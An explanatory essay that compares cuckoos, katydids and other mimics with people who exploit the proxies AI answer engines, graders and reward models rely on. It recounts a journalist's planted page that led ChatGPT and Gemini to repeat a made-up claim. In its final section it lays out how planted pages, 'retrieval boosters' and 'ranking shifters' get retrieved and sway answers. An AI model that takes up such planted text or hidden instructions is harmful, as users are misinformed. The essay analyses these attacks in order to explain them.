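# How outsiders exploit the signals that AI systems and their users rely on, compared with mimicry and parasitism in nature

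## What does it mean for an outsider to hijack a signal?

Animals, people and computer systems often have to act on things they cannot observe directly, so they rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins that usually accompany the thing that matters. A bird cannot inspect the genes of the chick it feeds, so it goes by signs such as the look of an egg, and a search engine uses a page's wording and the links that lead to it because it cannot check whether the page is true. Anyone who can produce the proxy can get the same response, even when the thing it stands for is absent. Biologists have studied this kind of exploitation since the nineteenth century as mimicry and parasitism, and people have begun to exploit AI systems in the same way.

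The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, often reed warblers, instead of building its own. The female removes one of the warblers' eggs and replaces it with one of hers, usually similar in colour and spotting. The warblers incubate it. Once hatched, the cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out, and the warblers go on feeding it until it is several times their size. The cuckoo exploits a rule that serves the warblers well in most nests, which is roughly to sit on the spotted eggs in the nest and feed whatever hatches.

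Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, used a comparable trick on chatbots. According to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he had a tip that changing what ChatGPT or Google's AI tools tell other people could be as easy as publishing an article on one's own website. So he wrote one on his little-visited personal site, ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described him as a talented hot dog eater, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, which puts the effort at about 20 minutes. Gizmodo also notes that Google's search-trend data for the topic is flat. Hardly anyone had asked the question, so Germain's page had almost no competition, and his success does not show that the trick would work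 on a question many sites already answer.

The warbler pays for its mistake with its own brood. ChatGPT lost nothing by its mistake; whoever believed the answer did.

### Signals, cues and the parties to a deception

A signal is a trait or message that evolved, or that someone made, to influence a receiver, meaning the animal, person or system that acts on it. A cue also informs a receiver, but it did not arise for that purpose. Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020), in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, call signals strategic and cues non-strategic. *The Indexical Voice*, a paper on what human and other primate voices reveal, describes a signal as something a speaker gives and a cue as something a speaker gives off. For example, a loud voice may suggest health or strength even if the speaker doesn't intend it to.

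Cues can turn into signals once their bearers start to display or exaggerate them. *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) notes that, according to current theory, many signalling systems began this way. The paper studies the process in a digital world of predators and prey where the prey could evolve new appearances. Links between web pages went through a similar change. They were a convenience for readers until search engines began to count them as votes, and then site owners began to make links in order to have them counted. A familiar voice on the telephone is still mostly a cue, because nobody acquired their voice as proof of identity.

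A mimic imitates another party's signal or cue and gains when the receiver confuses the imitation with the original. (Biologists call the original the "model", which means something else in AI, and they call the deceived receiver the "dupe".) How close the imitation has to be depends on the receiver. Older theory held that perfect resemblance was the best a mimic could do, but *Mimicry in motion and morphology* explains that, in more recent theory, the resemblance only has to be good enough to fool the receiver.

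Human eyes are a poor guide to whether a mimic fools its prey. Observers had long paired colour forms of the hamlet, a small predatory reef fish, with similar-looking harmless species, on the theory that prey let a harmless-looking fish come close. Pierotti, Wandycz and colleagues (2020), in *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish*, tested two of these pairs. They measured the light reflected from seven points on the body in 42 fish of five species, worked out what colours and how much detail a goby and a shrimp can see, and calculated whether either could tell the hamlet from the fish it supposedly mimics. The results were consistent with the butter hamlet passing for a butterflyfish, but did not support the black hamlet passing for a dusky damselfish, although people had found that resemblance plausible too.

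An imitation can also work on its receiver even when it looks different from the original to a human observer. *Molecular mimicry*, a paper on molecules that imitate other species' hormones, describes plant compounds that activate the receptor for the hormone oxytocin although only a small stretch of each compound resembles it. The whole molecules look different to a chemist, but the receptor responds to the part that fits. This is a worrying precedent for AI readers, because a text may work on them without convincing any person, or without any person seeing it.

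Casey and colleagues put the receiver's position in mathematical form. A sender has a type t (toxic or edible, for instance) and shows a signal s. The receiver sees s but not t, and has to choose an action A. The best it can do is to pick the action with the highest average payoff,

Σₜ U(t, A) · μ(t | s),

where U is what the action earns against a sender of type t, and μ(t | s) is the share of type t among all senders that show s. A mimic adds senders of the wrong type behind the same s. The receiver need not be stupid to fall for this. Acting on the signal stays the right policy as long as the average favours it, which is also why deceptive mimicry pays less as mimics become more common (frequency dependence).

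### Protection, lure and parasitism

In protective, or Batesian, mimicry, a harmless species resembles a dangerous one, so predators leave it alone. Some hoverflies, for example, look like stinging wasps. The predator misses a meal, and the wasps lose too, because each harmless insect in wasp colours makes the warning less reliable. Casey and colleagues distinguish this from Müllerian mimicry, in which several dangerous species share a warning. Bees and wasps share black and yellow colouring, and because the warning is true, predators benefit from learning it once for all of them.

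Aggressive mimicry draws the victim in. Marshall and Hill (2009), in *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid*, describe a katydid that preys on male cicadas by imitating a receptive female. When a male cicada sings, the female replies with a flick of her wings, and he approaches. The katydid imitates her reply with clicks and matching jerks of its body. It also responds effectively to the songs of many cicada species it has never met. Marshall and Hill propose that it exploits a pattern common to these duets, so it doesn't need a separate imitation for each species.

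A parasite lives off a host, and mimicry is only one way to do so. The cuckoo takes weeks of labour from the warbler, and looking like the warbler's own eggs only gets the cuckoo's egg past the first inspection.

Some animals combine these strategies. Pierotti and colleagues suggest that the colours of the butter hamlet, *Hypoplectrus unicolor*, may first have protected it from predators and only later helped it hunt. The cuckoo finch, an African brood parasite, may need a disguise just to get near a nest, and *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* tested whether the adult female passes for a harmless weaver. The study used museum skins to distinguish mimicry from family likeness, since a mimic should look more like the weavers than like its own closest relatives. Such claims do not always hold up when tested on the receiver. Researchers have taken the female common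 cuckoo's bubbling call for an imitation of a hawk, but *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo* found that shrikes react quite differently to that call and to a sparrowhawk's.

Most of the AI cases are closer to lures and parasites. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to ask a relative for money lures the victim much as the katydid does. A seller who gets a sales pitch into a chatbot's answers is more like the cuckoo, because someone else built the chatbot and attracted its users.

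### Why proxies drift away from goals

The vocabulary of mimicry has no good word for a party that sets up a test and rewards those who pass. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) supply one in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They also argue that a family of known problems shares one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. The best-known of these problems is Goodhart's law in economics, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

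Their scheme has four terms. A regulator is any entity with an apparent goal, and the goal is the state of affairs the regulator acts to bring about. Agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects in pursuit of the goal. The proxy is the output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to decide what to reward or select. In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi, as regulator, wanted fewer rats. It paid the city's residents, first for dead rats and later for tails alone. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but live rats without tails were seen around the city, and some residents bred rats for the bounty.

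A regulator can rarely do without a proxy. Officials in Hanoi could not continuously count the city's rats or foresee everything people might do to earn a cent per tail. Any regulator also needs a common scale for ranking options if it has to choose among them consistently.

According to John and colleagues, a pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer several causal routes to the proxy, some of which bypass the goal. Suppose a regulator pays for rat tails to encourage people to kill rats in the street and so reduce the population. People can also collect the payment by breeding rats, which works against the goal. Keeping food waste off the streets would reduce the population but earns nothing because it yields no tails. Routes that serve only the proxy are often easier, so agents shift their effort towards them,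 sometimes away from useful work that the proxy doesn't measure.

Hijacking a signal doesn't require anyone to plan it. In many birds and fish, females prefer males with red, orange or yellow carotenoid pigments, which biologists often take as a sign of good condition. Some male fish have evolved to make other pigments that may take fewer resources to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that intensify the colour without extra pigment. Males varied, females chose the red ones, and ways of being red that used fewer resources spread. John and colleagues find the same pattern in machine learning, where a search over many candidates will sooner or later find whatever raises the score most efficiently, regardless of its effect on the goal.

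The individual cases are well documented, but John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested the general claim that complexity leads to failure. By failure they mean that the proxy diverges from the goal, perhaps only slightly. Selection among the regulators themselves limits how far the proxy can drift, as when natural selection acts against females that choose mates badly. Without such selection, the agents' gains and the regulator's demands may keep driving each other up, a cycle the paper calls a proxy treadmill.

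### When the beneficiary stands outside

Everyone in that scheme is an insider, including the Hanoi rat breeder, who was one of the people offered the government's bounty. In a commentary published alongside John and colleagues' paper, Milind Watve, an independent researcher in Pune, uses academic publishing to show how outsiders can benefit too. Universities and funders judge researchers partly by the prestige of the journals that publish them. Commercial publishers aren't being judged, but they depend almost entirely on that prestige for their income. More prestigious journals often charge authors more and earn larger profits, while adding little to the goal of good research. Watve uses the term "proxy exploitation" for cases where a party outside a field profits from the field's proxies.

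In their reply, John and colleagues took up the term "proxy exploitation", mentioning publishers' profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent. They also thought the term described mimicry well, in response to another commentator, the biologist Peter Nonacs, who had raised the example of harmless prey that copy the warning colours of dangerous species. The warning system connects predators with dangerous prey, and the harmless species benefits from it as a third party.

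The two examples are less alike than the shared label suggests. A publisher owns a journal that has prestige and charges for access, whereas the hoverfly forges a wasp's colours. John and colleagues class the publishers' case as "open" proxy failure, meaning that the proxy is poor for reasons outside the process of optimising it. In open cases, they add, relying more heavily on the proxy may even help. That can hardly apply to forgery, because the hoverfly's disguise becomes more useful when a predator relies more heavily on wasp colours.

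Both kinds of profiteer occur around AI systems. An outside actor here is anyone who profits from a proxy that nobody set up to judge or reward them.

### How AI systems use proxies

A ranker puts items in order, for example the pages that match a search query. It cannot directly measure whether a page is true or useful, so it computes a score from what it can measure, such as how well the page's words match the query, the links from other sites, and sometimes what earlier users clicked. It then lists the highest-scoring pages first.

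An answer engine is a chatbot or search tool that retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them. A ranker or similar component picks a handful of pages, and a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) writes the answer. To influence that answer, a page must score well enough to be retrieved and be worded so that the language model draws on it. The user may see only a fluent paragraph, without the amateurish layout or unfamiliar site name that might have prompted doubt.

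An automated grader is an AI model that scores texts such as exam essays, scientific papers, job applications and the answers of other AI models. The operator supplies the text, usually with criteria, and gets back a mark or a verdict on which of two texts is better. In the simplest arrangement the grader has only the text, so it has to infer from the writing whether the experiment in a paper took place or whether an applicant can do the job.

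A reward model is an automated grader whose scores train another model. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and fit a model that gives every answer a number r. In the usual version the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a large gap between the numbers stands for a confident preference. The developers then train a second model to write answers with a high r. Here one proxy rests on another, because r stands in for what the raters chose, and their choices stand in for what is actually good. An ordinary grader's error misjudges one text. An error in r can become a habit of the trained model and turn up in answers to people who never heard of the raters.

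The table assigns the roles, with the warbler for comparison.

| Case | Receiver | Proxy | Original | Mimic | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo's egg | Warbler | Look of the egg and its place in the nest | The warbler's own egg | Cuckoo | The warbler |
| Web pages | Ranker or answer engine, and through it the user | Wording, links, fit to the question | Pages by people who know the subject | Author of a planted page | Misinformed users; honest publishers who lose their place |
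| Graded texts | Automated grader | How the text reads | Good work; for hidden instructions (text in a document that commands an AI reader), the operator's own commands | Whoever writes or alters the text to win the mark | Honest competitors; whoever relies on the mark |
| Training feedback | Reward model, and the model it trains | Recorded ratings and preferences | Sincere judgements by raters | Someone who submits ratings for another purpose | The developer; later users of the trained model |
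| Cloned voices | The person who takes the call | Sound of a familiar voice | The real speaker | A caller with a synthetic copy | The person deceived; often the speaker too |

The deceived receiver bears the loss only in the warbler's row and the last row. In the other rows, a machine is deceived and people bear the loss.

Some of the mimics in the table are not outsiders. An applicant who pads a CV to raise its score from an automated grader is the person the employer wants the grader to assess, so the applicant is an agent gaming a proxy. A firm that sells padding to applicants is an outsider and closely resembles Watve's publishers.

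Web publishers are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders. John and colleagues list search engine optimization, the practice of adjusting a site so that it ranks higher, among their examples of ordinary proxy failure. The search company is the regulator, relevance is the goal, the search algorithm is the proxy, and the websites are the agents. By this account, Germain was an insider because Google ranks whatever sites it indexes, and his hot dog page was an agent's usual gaming in an unusually pure form. But if the standard is the reader's goal of hearing from somebody who knows, someone who makes up everything on a page is an outsider who benefits from trust that informed sources earned, much as a hoverfly benefits from resembling a wasp. John and colleagues accept in general that whether a proxy has failed depends on who is treated as the regulator and the agent, and on which goal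 is considered.

What a search company can do depends on who the outsider is. A publisher who relies on search traffic year after year has something to lose, so the company can influence them by changing what it rewards. Someone who needs a single planted page to work for a week probably doesn't care about next year's ranking, so the company mostly has to find the page and remove it.

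## What decides whether mimics or their victims win in nature?

A warbler that sits on every spotted egg in its nest is usually right to do so. Whether such a rule pays depends on how often the signal is false and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the share of false signals among all those that look alike. Suppose the receiver gains b by accepting a true signal, loses c by accepting a false one, and gets nothing by rejecting either. Accepting every signal then earns an average of

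(1 − p) · b − p · c,

which is positive only while

p < b / (b + c).

Suppose a receiver gains 1 from accepting a true signal (b = 1) and loses 4 from accepting a false one (c = 4). The threshold is then 20 per cent false signals. If 10 per cent are false, a receiver that accepts every signal gains an average of 0.5 per signal (0.9 − 0.4). If 30 per cent are false, it loses an average of 0.5 (0.7 − 1.2), so it does better to ignore all signals, including the true ones.

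A predator that sees an insect in wasp colours accepts the signal by leaving the insect alone. Here b is the sting it avoids if the insect is a wasp, and c is the meal it misses if the insect is a hoverfly. If the sting matters four times as much as the meal, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and the predator should avoid these insects even when three in four are harmless. A warning of serious danger can therefore keep working with a far higher share of mimics than a promise of something mildly useful can.

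Lehmann and colleagues varied these stakes in their digital world of predators and prey. Half of the prey were born poisonous, a quarter were harmless, and a quarter were harmless but could evolve a false appearance. Predators almost always evolved to avoid poisonous prey when they lost more than about 20 per cent of their stored food by eating one. With weaker poison, they often kept eating everything, although they would have done better by telling the prey apart. The pressure was apparently too weak to produce that skill in about 4,200 generations. The potential mimics evolved a clear bias towards the poisonous look only at the higher poison levels, when predators were avoiding it.

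### What closer inspection is worth

Most receivers can look, listen or taste again before they decide. The value of a second look depends on its likelihood ratio, L, which is the probability of seeing a given feature if the signal is false, divided by the probability of seeing it if the signal is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the signal is false become

p / (1 − p) · L,

and the receiver should accept only while these odds are below b/c.

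In this example, b = 1 and c = 4 again, and the receiver has a free but imperfect detector that flags 60 per cent of false signals and 6 per cent of true ones. A false signal is therefore 10 times as likely as a true one to be flagged (a likelihood ratio of 10), and about 0.43 times as likely to go unflagged. If 10 per cent of signals are false, a flagged signal has about a 53 per cent chance of being false, and an unflagged one has a chance of under 5 per cent. The table gives the total payoff from 1,000 signals under three policies.

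| Share of false signals | Accept everything | Reject only what the detector flags | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 915 | 0 |
| 10% | 500 | 686 | 0 |
| 30% | −500 | 178 | 0 |
| 50% | −1,500 | −330 | 0 |

With the detector, the receiver can go on using the signal until about 37 per cent of signals are false, compared with 20 per cent without it. But the receiver should act on the detector's warnings only when more than about 2.4 per cent of signals are false. Below that, it would lose more by rejecting true signals than by being fooled by mimics. An animal that accepts a suspicious-looking signal may therefore be doing the best it can.

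Birds seem to inspect prey more when a signal becomes unreliable. He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022), in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, set out 4,800 mealworms on coloured plastic squares in six parks in Nanning, China, and six in Kyoto, Japan. One colour always marked harmless mealworms. Another marked a mixture of mealworms injected with bitter quinine and harmless "mimics", whose share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20 percentage points. Wild birds most often attacked a mealworm and then left part of it when the mimics' share was 40 or 60 per cent, rather than at the extremes, where the colour reliably predicted the taste.

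On a second measure, the share of attacked prey that birds rejected, results differed between the two cities. In Kyoto this share again peaked in the middle, but in Nanning it fell as mimics became more common, as would be expected if the birds simply dropped whatever tasted bitter. He and colleagues also tested each proportion of mimics in only one park per city, so differences between parks may have affected the results. They had predicted a peak at 50 per cent because uncertainty about the prey is greatest there. By the arithmetic above, inspection is most useful at the acceptance threshold, where trusting the signal and ignoring it work equally well. That threshold is 50 per cent only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

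### Why mimics do best when they are rare

A mimic benefits only while receivers accept its signal. Each additional mimic raises p, and as p approaches the threshold, receivers that inspect or ignore the signal begin to do better than those that trust it. Receivers may learn to do this within a lifetime or evolve to do it over many generations. The mimics then lose their advantage, which makes their success frequency-dependent. Because real predators differ in hunger and experience, a mimic's success should decline gradually as p rises rather than collapse at one exact value.

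An advantage for the rare form does not by itself prove mimicry. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, discuss damselflies in which some females are coloured like males and others are not. Mating can take hours, which exposes a female to predators and keeps her from feeding and laying eggs, so a female that passes for a male may benefit by being left alone. If so, her success should depend on how many male-like females there are for each real male. But males may instead learn to look for whichever kind of female is most common. Any rare colour would then help, whether or not it resembled a male, and a female's success would depend on how common her form was relative to other female forms. Both explanations predict that rare females do well, so researchers can distinguish them only by testing which of these ratios better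 predicts female success.

### Why poor imitations survive

Many mimics only roughly resemble the species they copy, even though predators should eat the worst mimics first. The acceptance rule explains part of this. If a sting matters four times as much as a meal and 10 per cent of the insects in wasp colours are harmless hoverflies, a predator should attack only when an insect's appearance is more than 36 times as likely in a hoverfly as in a wasp. A slightly wrong stripe is rarely such strong evidence, so the predator should usually leave the insect alone.

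The predator also has to learn which flaws, such as a wrong stripe, give a mimic away. A predator learns nothing about an insect it avoids, so a mimic that is good enough to be left alone also protects other mimics from discovery. In *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, McLean and Herberstein tested this explanation on Australian spiders and insects that resemble ants. They recorded the walking paths of ants, mimics and ordinary prey, and trained a statistical classifier to separate ants from edible animals. When the training data included mimics, the classifier identified 74 per cent of the mimics' paths as prey. When it was trained only on ants and ordinary prey, to represent a predator that avoids risky meals, it identified 56 per cent. For body outlines seen from above, the figure fell from 99 to 85 per cent.

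But experience with mimics also led to more mistakes about ants. The classifier trained on everything mistook 47 per cent of the ants' paths for those of prey, compared with 3 per cent for the one with limited training. A real predator with that error rate would often attack ants by mistake.

McLean and Herberstein then simulated a predator that learns only from what it attacks. It soon classed over 70 per cent of mimics as food when they made up a third of the animals it met, but reached only 58 per cent when they made up 5 per cent. Rare mimics can therefore remain imperfect because predators get little practice with them. These tests involved no living predators, so they show what a predator could learn from the available information, not what birds or spiders actually do with it. McLean and Herberstein found no support for two rival explanations, that a convincing walk makes up for a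 poor shape or that quick movement hides the flaws.

### How shared signals form and break down

So far this section has treated the originals as fixed, but they can evolve too. Casey and colleagues simulated all the parties evolving together. In their model, a prey animal's signal is a point in a space of possible appearances, and each predator avoids one region of that space and eats everything outside it. In every generation, predators and prey meet at random, more successful strategies leave more copies, and mutation adds new ones. The runs begin in what game theorists call babbling, where appearance carries no information and predators eat whatever they meet.

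When all the prey are toxic, a warning signal soon forms. It starts when a mutant predator happens to avoid the look of some toxic prey, or when mutant prey happen to have a look that some predators already avoid. Both sides benefit, so both strategies spread. Predators that ignore the signal then poison themselves and prey that abandon it get eaten, which keeps the convention in place even if the look slowly drifts. Avoidance benefits predators even more when other toxic species adopt the signal. Casey and colleagues call such a group of honest signallers a ring.

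When all the prey were nourishing, they kept evolving towards whatever appearance predators avoided, and the predators kept evolving to avoid something else. Which side did better depended on how broadly the predators generalised. The predators could keep eating if each avoided only a narrow range of appearances, but the prey stayed protected if predators avoided a very wide range.

When both toxic and nourishing prey are present, the system cycles. Toxic prey come to share a warning signal, forming a mimicry ring. Nourishing prey then copy the signal, which reduces what predators gain by heeding it. The signal still works with some mimics, but eventually a mutant predator that ignores it eats better than its cautious rivals. Its descendants take over, and the toxic prey have to start again from signals that carry no information. The number of mimics needed to cause this collapse depends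 on the same trade-off as the acceptance threshold, between avoiding poison and missing meals.

Casey and colleagues cite evidence that originals do evolve away from their mimics, as the chase requires, but few studies have followed such changes because several rounds of escape and pursuit would take so long. Their simulation is simpler than most habitats. It has one kind of predator and one avoided region, whereas a real predator may face several mimicry rings at once. They speculate that signals last longer when imitating them takes more resources.

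Originals may be unable to escape their mimics by changing a signal if too many parties depend on it. Casey and colleagues give a molecular example from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Its spike protein contains a short sequence, cut by human enzymes, that imitates the cutting sites in many of the body's own proteins. Enzymes that changed to exclude the virus would still have to recognise all those proteins, which limits how far the system can change.

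### Unequal stakes and rare enemies

One side of a deception usually has more to lose than the other. A cuckoo loses its offspring if the host throws out the egg, while a warbler that raises a cuckoo loses a brood but may live to breed again. Selection on cuckoos to get past their hosts should therefore be stronger than selection on hosts to stop them. Biologists call this the life–dinner principle, after the fable in which a hare outruns a hound because the hare is running for its life and the hound only for its dinner.

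The katydid that lures cicadas, by contrast, risks only a meal, while the cicada risks its life. Cicadas may still fail to evolve resistance because the katydid is rare. A male cicada that became wary of every reply to his song would also miss real females, and if most replies come from females, he could lose more offspring through caution than he saved. Biologists call this the rare enemy effect, and the first row of the table above shows it too. Rarity also matters over generations, since most males may never meet a katydid and so pass on no resistance to it.

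The katydid's second advantage is its versatility. Marshall and Hill recorded its replies to 26 cicada species, including some from New Zealand and North America, where this Australian predator does not live. It clicked after the correct part of the song more than half the time for 22 species, and more than 90 per cent of the time for 18.

The katydid can do this because of how the cicadas' duet works. The male's song may be long and peculiar to his species, but it usually contains a fairly short element that stops abruptly, and the female answers this with a wing flick lasting about a thousandth of a second. Her flick has almost no structure, so the male recognises it mainly by its timing. Marshall and Hill measured reply delays of 29 to 68 milliseconds in a few cicada species, and an average of 58 milliseconds in a wild katydid. The two researchers could attract males of many species by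 snapping their fingers at the right moment. The features that identify a species are mostly in the male's song, where they help the female choose, so the katydid can ignore them and respond to the abrupt ending the songs share.

This general rule fails on some complicated songs, and one New Zealand species drew almost nothing but mistimed replies. The evidence for captures comes from cages, where katydids lured and ate several cicadas. In the wild, Marshall and Hill saw a katydid attract one male, which flew off in time. They also noticed that males of *Kobonga oxleyi*, a species that katydids answer in the wild, were unusually hard to fool with finger snaps. Predation may have made them sensitive to bad timing. Marshall and Hill suggest that cicadas could also evolve false cues that make katydids click too early while real females stay silent. This would make the shared rule less reliable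 for katydids, and would harm cicadas less than distrusting every reply.

### How hosts respond to brood parasites

The most direct defence that birds have evolved against raising other species' young is to recognise the foreign egg. *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) compared two related birds that breed in the same reserve in southern China. Common cuckoos exploit the Oriental magpie-robins there but are not known to exploit the white-rumped shamas. Yang and Zhang replaced one egg in each nest with a blue clay egg that looked nothing like the hosts' own. The magpie-robins rejected it in 19 of 39 nests (48.7 per cent) and the shamas in 8 of 35 (22.9 per cent).

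The difference fits the idea that parasitism sharpens recognition, but two species can differ for many reasons, and Yang and Zhang did not know how often cuckoos visited the magpie-robins. They also tested the effect of a forgery's quality by placing eggs just outside the nest cup. Birds have an old habit of rolling stray eggs back in. Magpie-robins retrieved none of 24 clay eggs but 13 of 24 eggs taken from their own species, so foreign eggs that matched more closely were more likely to be retrieved.

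Hosts can also evolve eggs that are harder to forge. In some species, each female's eggs closely resemble one another but differ in colour and markings from other females' eggs, so the pattern works like a signature. A parasite cannot match all the signatures at once. Frequency dependence helps the victims here, because when many parasites come to match a common signature, females with rare ones do better and the population's eggs become more varied.

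Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared egg signatures with parents' ability to recognise foreign eggs in three small African warblers at one site in Zambia. The cuckoo finch parasitises two of these species, and its hatchlings usually outcompete all the host's young. Spottiswoode and Stevens measured how different two eggs looked by combining ten measures of colour, brightness and pattern into a single distance. They then swapped one egg in each test nest for one from another nest of the same species, and used the rejections to estimate how small a difference the parents could detect.

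| Species | Average distance between eggs of the species | Distance at which rejection begins | Foreign eggs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia (host) | 0.651 | 0.467 | 63 of 125 |
| Red-faced cisticola (host) | 0.381 | 0.283 | 33 of 59 |
| Rattling cisticola (no parasitism recorded at the site) | 0.461 | 0.374 | 23 of 37 |

Prinias have the most varied eggs but are the worst at recognising foreign ones, while red-faced cisticolas have the least varied eggs but are the best at recognising foreign ones. Spottiswoode and Stevens paired images and measurements of real cuckoo finch eggs with those of random host eggs, then used their experimental results to estimate the chance that the host would reject the parasite's egg. The estimates were 49 per cent for prinias and 52 per cent for red-faced cisticolas. The second estimate rests on only seven cuckoo finch eggs, and the measured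 traits explained only about a quarter of the variation in either host's decisions. On this evidence, the two defences seem to work about equally well, with about half of the parasite's eggs getting past each.

One reason hosts stop at half is that stricter standards would sometimes make them throw out an odd-looking egg of their own. Cuckoo finches attempted to parasitise at least 19 per cent of prinia nests and 8 per cent of red-faced cisticola nests, so in most nests a suspicious host could only lose its own eggs. Varied eggs also have drawbacks, because a colour that helps a host recognise its own egg may be worse camouflage or offer less protection from the sun. When people introduced village weavers to places without the cuckoo that parasitises them, the weavers' eggs became less varied over the generations.

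Another response is tolerance, or reducing the damage a parasite does instead of keeping it out. A bird with time to raise another brood in the same season, for example, loses less from one parasitised nest. In the acceptance rule, tolerance lowers c and so raises the share of false eggs a host can accept before rejection becomes the better choice. A host that accepts an egg is not necessarily tolerant, since it may be unable to tell the egg from its own or may stand to lose more from mistaken rejections. Cuckoo finch hosts can save little from a parasitised nest, so any tolerance would have to come from breeding again.

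A host can also win, and the parasite may survive by using other hosts. None of the 211 rattling cisticola nests recorded at the Zambian site contained a cuckoo finch egg, although the finch uses this species elsewhere in Africa. The cisticolas still reject eggs that differ from their own. Their eggs are fairly varied, and they are fairly good at recognising foreign ones. Spottiswoode and Stevens think the birds are probably former hosts that defeated the parasite, but could not rule out that they occasionally remove a parasite's egg before anyone sees it. Nobody observed the finches giving up on this host. Cuckoo finches at the site still use the other two warblers, with distinct races specialising on different hosts, so one species' success need not reduce parasitism of the others.

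### The proxy treadmill

Mimicry can also arise between parties that belong together, such as a mother and her embryo. McCoy and Haig discuss early pregnancy in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, which compares honest signals in nature with high-stakes exams. A mother invests a great deal in carrying a child, and her body ends some pregnancies early and sustains others without her awareness. According to their theory, it uses hormones as a proxy for the embryo's quality.

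According to John and colleagues, the mother's body originally used luteinizing hormone as a proxy for an embryo's viability. Embryos then evolved to make chorionic gonadotropin, which mimics that hormone and improves their chances of being kept. Mothers could evolve to respond less to the signal or to contribute less to sustaining the pregnancy, so that an embryo needed a stronger signal to survive. Embryos evolved to produce more chorionic gonadotropin, and human embryos now make enormous amounts of it.

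They also changed the molecule so that it stays in the blood for longer. For a hormone produced at a steady rate and cleared in proportion to its concentration, the level it settles at is

production rate × half-life / ln 2.

An embryo that doubles its hormone's half-life doubles the hormone's concentration without producing any more of it, and a mother's body that responds to concentration will respond as it would to a more vigorous embryo.

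John and colleagues attribute three effects to this kind of proxy treadmill. The first is instability, because each new way of producing the signal changes its value and prompts a new response. The second is escalation, as when the mother demands more of the same hormone and embryos supply it. The third is elaboration, in which the signal changes in kind, as when embryos alter the hormone or mothers start to rely on additional signals. *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers* proposes a similar history for tanagers' colour-intensifying feathers, in which females came under pressure to add new tests.

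Receivers may keep relying on old tests even after those tests have stopped being very informative. A peahen that ignored long tails while other peahens still preferred them would have short-tailed sons that attracted few mates, so she would lose by being the first to change. But John and colleagues acknowledge that some signals cannot inflate because they depend directly on the quality they indicate, and that costly signals may stay informative even as they grow.

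The hormone account is an interpretation of the genetic and physiological evidence. *Selfish evolution of placental hormones* offers a different account of how chorionic gonadotropin evolved, but treats the two as compatible. If McCoy and Haig are right, the embryo is a mimic, but it is also the agent that the test exists to judge, with the mother as regulator. Their interests overlap, since both gain when a healthy embryo passes, and the mother can often restore some of the test's value by raising the standard. A prinia cannot deal with a cuckoo finch in that way, because she gains nothing by accepting the finch's egg, however well it matches her own.

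## How can a planted web page change what a chatbot answers?

A planted page has to get through several selections before it can change an answer, and each selection relies on a different proxy. Suppose someone asks an answer engine for the best office chair. The engine turns the question into one or more search queries and sends them to a search system that has already indexed many pages. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage search in which a fast method, such as matching words, finds candidate pages and a finer measure of relevance ranks them. The top few pages go to the language model, which usually links to its sources in the answer.

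The finer measure often compares meanings. A program converts the query and each page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If q and d are the lists for a query and a page, a common score is their cosine similarity,

(q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. A page that repeats the question in a heading and then answers it falsely can therefore outscore an expert's page that uses different words.

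Wen, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of text that a publisher can write to influence a chatbot's answer. A "retrieval booster" resembles the questions people are likely to ask, and publishers write many versions to cover different phrasings. A "ranking shifter" is meant to change what the model writes about a product once the model has received the page. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the cues that such text targets, including a match with the request, apparent expertise, supporting evidence, prominence and favourable comparison with rivals. The table lists these cues in the order a page meets them.

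| Step | What matters | Proxy | How a publisher can imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Whether the page answers the question | Shared words and similar meaning | Headings phrased as likely questions |
| Selection of pages | Whether the source is reliable | The site it appears on, references, signs of expertise | Posting on a site the engine often cites; adding statistics and quotations |
| Synthesis | Which claims are true and important | Prominence, repetition, confident wording | A short recommendation that is easy to reuse |
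| Citation | Whether the source supports the answer | A link next to the claim | Getting the planted page cited |

At the last step the receiver is the user, who may take a link as a sign that someone has checked the claim. If the planted claim appears nowhere else, the chance that it reaches the user is

P(claim in answer) = P(page retrieved) × P(claim used | page retrieved).

If a planted page comes up in one search in ten and sways the model in half of those searches, it changes 5 per cent of answers. Many experiments measure only how often the text sways the model, because the researchers give the model the edited text directly. Wen, Zhang and colleagues compared five academic methods and found that all five assumed the text had already reached the set of candidate pages.

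### Questions that nobody else has answered

It is easiest to get a planted page retrieved when the question falls in a data void, meaning that few or no reliable pages address it. A search system ranks pages against one another, so one comes first even when all of them are poor. Thomas Germain's hot dog page of February 2026 filled such a void. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that a growing number of people use the same trick.

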